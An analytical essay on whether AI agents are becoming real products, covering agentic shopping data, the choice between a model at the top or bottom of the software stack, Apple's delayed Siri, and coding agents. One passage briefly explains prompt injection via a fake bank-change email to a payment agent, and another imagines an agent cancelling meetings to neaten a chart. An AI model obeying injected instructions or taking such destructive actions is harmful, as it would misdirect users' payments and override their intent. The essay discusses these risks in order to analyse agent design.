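In *16 November 2025*, Evans (2025) wrote that saying people would shop by agent was a lot easier than working out how, or even if, it would happen. The first results supported him. OpenAI had added Instant Checkout, a button for buying products inside ChatGPT, but was pulling back by March 2026. Shopify, which runs online stores for millions of merchants, said only about a dozen of them had been connected.

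The products improved quickly after that. Meta launched a personal agent, Muse, in September. Battelle (2026), in *Get An Agent Who Works For You*, described positive reviews and a rise to first place in app downloads, but warned that such agents really work for the platforms that supply them. In November OpenAI made another attempt at shopping with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its new Dots agents make purchases, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Downloads and launches don't show how many people gave these agents tasks.

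*Agentic Commerce and Cart Construction* (Thompson, 2026) collects some figures for completed purchases on Black Friday, November 27. The payments company Stripe, which sponsors Stratechery, reported that spending through agents was 95% higher than on the previous Friday and that 49% more people had shopped that way. People buy more on Black Friday anyway, so Stripe's comparison with an ordinary Friday exaggerates the underlying growth. Shopify's president said that sales through agents in its Shop app were about 3.3 times those of a year earlier.

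Neither company said how large agents' sales were, and a growth rate means little without a starting figure. The analyst Eric Seufert called the outcome disappointing and wondered whether there had been more than a few thousand agent transactions the year before. He was guessing, but if there had been 9,000, then 3.3 times as many would be about 30,000, slightly more than the 27,000 orders Shopify's merchants were processing each minute that morning.

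Thompson objects that everyone is counting the wrong thing. He says he has spent a lot of money with the help of agents, and none of it is in Stripe's total for purchases by agents. He compares a good agent to his producer, who spent weeks discussing a home studio with him, worked out what equipment it needed and filled an online shopping cart, so that Thompson only had to click "buy". Seufert calls it "agentic discovery" when an agent finds products and leaves the buyer to pay, and he expects this to be the main role for outside agents in shopping. An agent that picked three coats and sent its user to the shops' own websites would fit both descriptions, but Stripe's total would not include the purchase.

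So the Black Friday figures probably understate how much agents help people shop. Thompson's studio is weaker evidence against Evans's doubt, though, because Thompson already knew he wanted one, and he admits he has to rely on personal anecdotes. Stripe's most useful figure may be that a third of the people who bought through an agent on Black Friday were doing so for the first time. The other two-thirds had done it before, which is an early sign of the habit Evans was looking for, though Stripe didn't say how often.

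## What turns a demonstration into a product

If a model will always make some mistakes, anyone building a product around it has to decide how to handle them. In his July 2025 column on error rates, Evans described two approaches. A company can put the model at the bottom of the stack, wrapped in ordinary software that gives it one narrow job and controls what happens to the answer. Or it can put the model in charge at the top and let it call ordinary programs whenever it needs an exact answer.

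### Paying an invoice

Suppose a timber merchant emails a company an invoice for £1,460. Somebody has to read it, check that the company ordered and received the timber, and send the money to the right account.

With the model at the bottom, an accounts-payable program opens the invoice and uses the model only to extract the supplier, the invoice number, the order number and the total. The program then follows fixed rules to compare the total with the order, check that the warehouse recorded a delivery and that nobody has already paid, and send the money to the bank account on file. If the model misreads the total as £1,640, that figure won't match the order, and the program passes the invoice to a clerk.

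These rules catch a misread total only when there is an order to compare it with. If the company gets 10,000 invoices a month and the model misreads 1% of the totals, 100 are wrong. If nine in ten invoices have a purchase order, the program stops about 90 of the bad ones and pays about ten wrong amounts. It also stops some good invoices, such as when the merchant bills two orders together and the total matches neither, and the clerk has to sort those out.

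With the model at the top, the clerk asks an agent to pay the merchant. The agent searches the inbox, looks up the order and fills in the payment. It can handle the combined bill by reading the merchant's covering note and adding up the two orders. But if the merchant sent a corrected invoice on Tuesday and the agent opens Monday's, the tools will return exactly what the agent requested and the payment will still be wrong. The agent may also find an email, apparently from the merchant, announcing a new bank account. People fall for this fraud too, but a program that pays only the account on file doesn't read such emails.

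A company can combine the designs. The agent works out which orders the invoice covers, and a payment program that the agent can't alter blocks payments to any unfamiliar account. This is less convenient, since a merchant who really has changed banks must wait for a clerk to phone. Even people who build financial agents are cautious about handing financial decisions to AI. Renbarger reported from a September 2026 conference of founders and investors that it was still early days for doing so.

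Narrow jobs also make it easier to compare models. *AI Agents Reading List* (Hutchison, 2026) describes an Amazon team that used Anthropic's Sonnet model to label tickets. Before switching to another model, the team ran it on the same live tickets and kept using Sonnet's labels while reviewing the results. The switch saved Amazon millions. A similar trial would be much harder for an agent that runs errands, because two agents can take different routes to different but acceptable results.

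### Apple's features and Apple's assistant

Apple provided a large test of putting the model beneath other software. In his June 2024 essay on the AI maximalist view, Evans pointed out that Apple had "built an LLM with no chatbot". An iPhone owner could press "summarise" and get a summary, but couldn't type a question straight into Apple's model, so nobody could get it to recommend putting glue on pizza, as Google's Gemini had. If somebody wanted ideas for cooking the groceries in a photo, Apple would offer to pass the request to ChatGPT without any of the personal information on the phone. OpenAI, rather than Apple, would then be responsible for any bad recipes. Evans expected many AI products to become features in this way, like the spell-checker, which was a separate $74 program in 1987.

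Apple's plan also included a new Siri that was much closer to an agent. It was supposed to use what the phone knew about its owner and act within and across apps. Apple told the blogger John Gruber on March 7, 2025, that this would take longer than it had thought, according to TidBITS's *Apple Delays “More Personalized” Siri* (2025). Apple had already run a television commercial for one of the missing features. Gruber could forgive a delay, but he accused Apple of having "pitched a story that wasn't true" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

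Evans responded that spring with an essay called "Apple innovation and execution". Its summary line, reproduced by Bored Reading, is that the delay mattered, but Apple's failure to see it coming mattered more. According to *Apple Might Be Having Its Windows Vista Moment, Says Analyst* (2025), he also thought Apple had launched its Vision Pro headset before it was ready. He asked whether the company was drifting into the kind of poor execution that produced Windows Vista, Microsoft's buggy 2007 operating system.

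Willison suspected a technical cause. The new Siri would have access to private data, read messages from strangers and be able to act, which he called the worst possible combination for prompt injection. In this attack, somebody hides instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The fake change of bank account would be more dangerous if the email could also make the agent ignore its usual checks.

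In February 2026 Evans told Stratechery that Apple had proposed an assistant "completely immune from prompt injection" but still hadn't shipped it, and that Google didn't have one working either. He thought building one was far harder than Apple had realised, though he still considered Apple's concept almost unmatched.

The delay gives some support to Evans's preference for narrow features, which limit the damage an error can do. In Stratechery's *Apple AI's Platform Pivot Potential*, Thompson wrote that the tools for editing text and summarising messages had come out without a problem, while the ambitious Siri had not. He thought Apple had tried to do too much at once and should first have built an assistant that could reliably turn on the lights. But he was too generous about the summaries, whose errors still reached users. In January 2025 Apple switched off its summaries of news notifications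 after the BBC complained that one had attributed a false story to it.

The delay also raises doubts about part of Evans's 2024 argument. He had thought the personal information on the phone would be Apple's most defensible advantage, but Apple couldn't finish the feature that relied on it most. If Willison was right, the same information that made Siri useful also made it worth attacking. Apple's management may also have been at fault, and we can't separate the two causes from one company's failure. In June 2026, Thompson still called the 2024 launch "bungled" in Stratechery's *The iPhone’s Last Stand*.

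Meanwhile, enthusiasts had started to build the assistant themselves. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and connect to their accounts. Evans took it as evidence of pent-up demand. He imagined asking it to turn his calendar, email and sales records into an elegant chart every morning. The chart looks untidy because some names don't fit, so he asks for something neater, and the agent cancels those meetings. Read-only access to the calendar would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from moving a pub lunch by 90 minutes. An enthusiast can decide how much access to grant and repair any damage. Evans argues that a company selling to a billion people has to make that choice for them, and most of them have never opened a command line.

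### What happened when people tried agents in 2025

Early tests found a gap between what companies advertised and what users could do. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, reviewed the advertised uses of 102 commercial agents and had 31 people try typical tasks with two of them, OpenAI's Operator and a rival called Manus. The participants were generally impressed, but they often misunderstood what the agents could do, and the agents were poor at recognising when they needed help.

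The time horizons METR measures have grown so much since then that these results are outdated as a measure of ability. Operator's failure at a task is weak evidence that an agent released in late 2026 would fail at it too.

The users' confusion may have lasted longer. In *What working with agents is like (for educators who don’t know)*, Caulfield (2026) says he repeatedly gave up trying to describe his work because the gap between the public's idea of AI and a practitioner's was so vast. He has an agent that collects the actions of US presidential administrations from news reports and removes duplicates, and a separate step that rates more than 30,000 events for significance and controversy. He thinks many people still have a 2024 understanding of AI. Better models can make this problem worse, because what people learned from last year's failures soon goes out of date.

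Caulfield's project also shows how much of the work comes before the agent runs. He had to decide what counted as an event and how to tell when two reports described the same one, and he made many false starts. Evans makes the same point about companies.

### Improvised and institutional software

Evans told Stratechery that the hard part of making software for an obscure process inside a big company is discovering that the problem exists, finding the right way to solve it and getting customers to buy the result, rather than writing the code. A typical large American company uses 350 to 450 separate online applications, according to data he has published. He answered the criticism that AI startups are thin wrappers around somebody else's model by saying that all of those applications are thin wrappers around a database. He gave the example of Everlaw, which sells software for searching legal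 documents. Its customers could rent the underlying technology from Amazon, but lawyers want a finished product, a support team and somebody to blame when it fails.

His September 2026 essay on tools and transformation develops this into an account of where software comes from. Evans places a company's tools on a spectrum from improvised to institutional. A firm that hires ten graduates a year can track them with email and a shared spreadsheet. PwC, which hires 3,000 to 4,000, needs dedicated software. But a small team inside PwC may still keep its own spreadsheet of candidates because the official system is too rigid.

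A task moves towards institutional software when many people do it often, in the same way, and money depends on it. The company then needs security, maintenance, an audit trail and somebody accountable. In the timber invoice example, a builder with six suppliers might let an agent prepare the payments, then glance at them on Friday. A company with 10,000 invoices a month has to be able to show an auditor who approved each one. An employee there who invents a better method can't adopt it alone, because the process involves several departments and other people's software. Evans expects that change to require a purchasing decision and an 18-month sales process.

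Evans groups chatbots with improvised tools like Excel and email. They will take some tasks from older software and lose others to new applications. This also explains why boards are disappointed when every employee gets a chatbot. A few people use it heavily, others use it a couple of times a week, and the company processes invoices as it did before. Companies therefore run pilots, and about half of them work. But five or ten pilots cover only a small part of a company with hundreds of processes.

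The writer Dan Davies describes the same tension from the IT department's side. The department wants one secure and consistent source of data, but everybody else finds it quicker to open Excel. Davies also thinks it is now hard to doubt that people will make their own software with AI, because early adopters are already paying to do it.

Evans called it delusional to expect middle managers in accounts payable to replace software companies this way. Thompson agreed, but pointed out that people in 1993 could have dismissed the idea that audiences would want material made by other users, and it took decades to prove them wrong.

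Cheap code also matters more than Evans's slogan suggests. A tool that saves £3,000 a year isn't worth £40,000 of programmers' time, but it may be worth an afternoon with a coding agent. Evans writes that many successful software companies followed half a dozen failed attempts at the same problem. If each attempt costs less, somebody should find the right approach sooner. He accepts part of this when he writes that AI moves the thresholds at which a company buys or builds a tool. But failed attempts still take up customers' time, and AI doesn't make a finance department more willing to test six payment systems.

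The AI companies' own behaviour supports Evans. He noted that by September 2026 the big labs had set up businesses to help customers deploy their models. *The biggest unresolved question in AI right now* (Bishop, 2026) reports that one theme of an October industry summit was how far most companies lagged behind Anthropic's own gains from AI. Anthropic's customers can buy its models, but they don't have its staff or habits.

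### Coding agents

Coding agents are the strongest counterexample to Evans's doubts, because they already do long tasks for people who pay for them. In November 2025 Evans reported that Cursor, an AI coding assistant, had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue less than two years after raising its first investment. He said its $29.3 billion valuation might be frothy, "but people are buying products".

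Evans went further in his May 2026 presentation. On a slide about a "generational change in software development", he charted what companies were spending on different uses of AI that March. Coding ranked first, on a scale that ran to $4 billion a year. He captioned the chart "ChatGPT, make me a chart of product-market fit". He also quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on one or two people building in a week what once took dozens of people months.

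This is more a change of emphasis than of mind. Evans had already exempted coding from his complaint about product-market fit in February 2025, and his reasons for treating it as special have stayed much the same. Programmers' work is easy to test, and they are unusually free to choose how they do it, much more so than a clerk in accounts payable.

Evans may have become less doubtful about agents in general, though the evidence is slight. In his November 2025 presentation, he included "Agentic?" in a list of AI ideas that might not last and reminded the audience how many early internet ideas had failed. In the May 2026 version of the list, browsers, voice and wearables still had question marks, but he had dropped agents, though he may only have wanted the space. In the later presentation, he still asked whether the model belongs at the top or the bottom of the stack.

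Thompson asked Evans whether the industry was extrapolating too much from coding, and Evans agreed that it was. An agent can test its own program but has no equivalent way to test whether a client will like a proposal. Coding agents can still affect work they cannot do directly, because they can write ordinary software that does it.

A third way to handle the timber invoice would be for the company to ask a coding agent to write a program that reads this merchant's invoices, which always have the same layout, and test it on last year's. The program would then run without a model and treat every invoice the same way. A mistake in it would affect every invoice with the feature that triggers it, but a programmer could fix it once. Evans's objection that somebody must check every answer applies much less to this approach, because most of the checking happens before the program is used.

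The arrangement works until the merchant changes the layout. Then somebody has to notice that the totals are wrong and know which program to repair. If the employee who asked for the program has left, the company has the same problem it has always had with spreadsheets that only one person understood.
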